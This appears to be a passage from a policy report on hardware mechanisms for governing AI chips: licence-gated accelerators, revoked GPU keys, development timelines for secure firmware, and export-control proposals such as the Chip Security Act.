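| A published list of revoked GPU keys | None found in NVIDIA's documentation | A decision by NVIDIA |
| Accelerators that stop without a licence | Secure startup and protected memory in some chips | New firmware, and a law or contract that decides who signs |
| Security blocks throughout the chip | None | New chips and the same legal authority |

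In 2024 Petrie thought that a robust firmware version might take about six months to develop, and that public documents suggested the H100 had the necessary security features. Ansari was more cautious in April 2026, and judged that licensing built on existing security hardware was a near-term prospect but that a version able to resist governments with physical access to the chips still needed research and development. For the related idea of counting computations on the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Until then, older chips without the feature would keep working.

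Governments could make some of these features a condition of sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic check-ins with a server to verify a chip's location as one possible mechanism, but questions whether such controls would preserve foreign buyers' trust in US technology. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of US policy proposals, lists offline licensing as one way to enforce conditions on exported chips. A manufacturer might accept such conditions to sell in markets that export controls would otherwise close. A buyer who could get comparable chips elsewhere would have less reason to accept a licence that someone else could refuse to renew.
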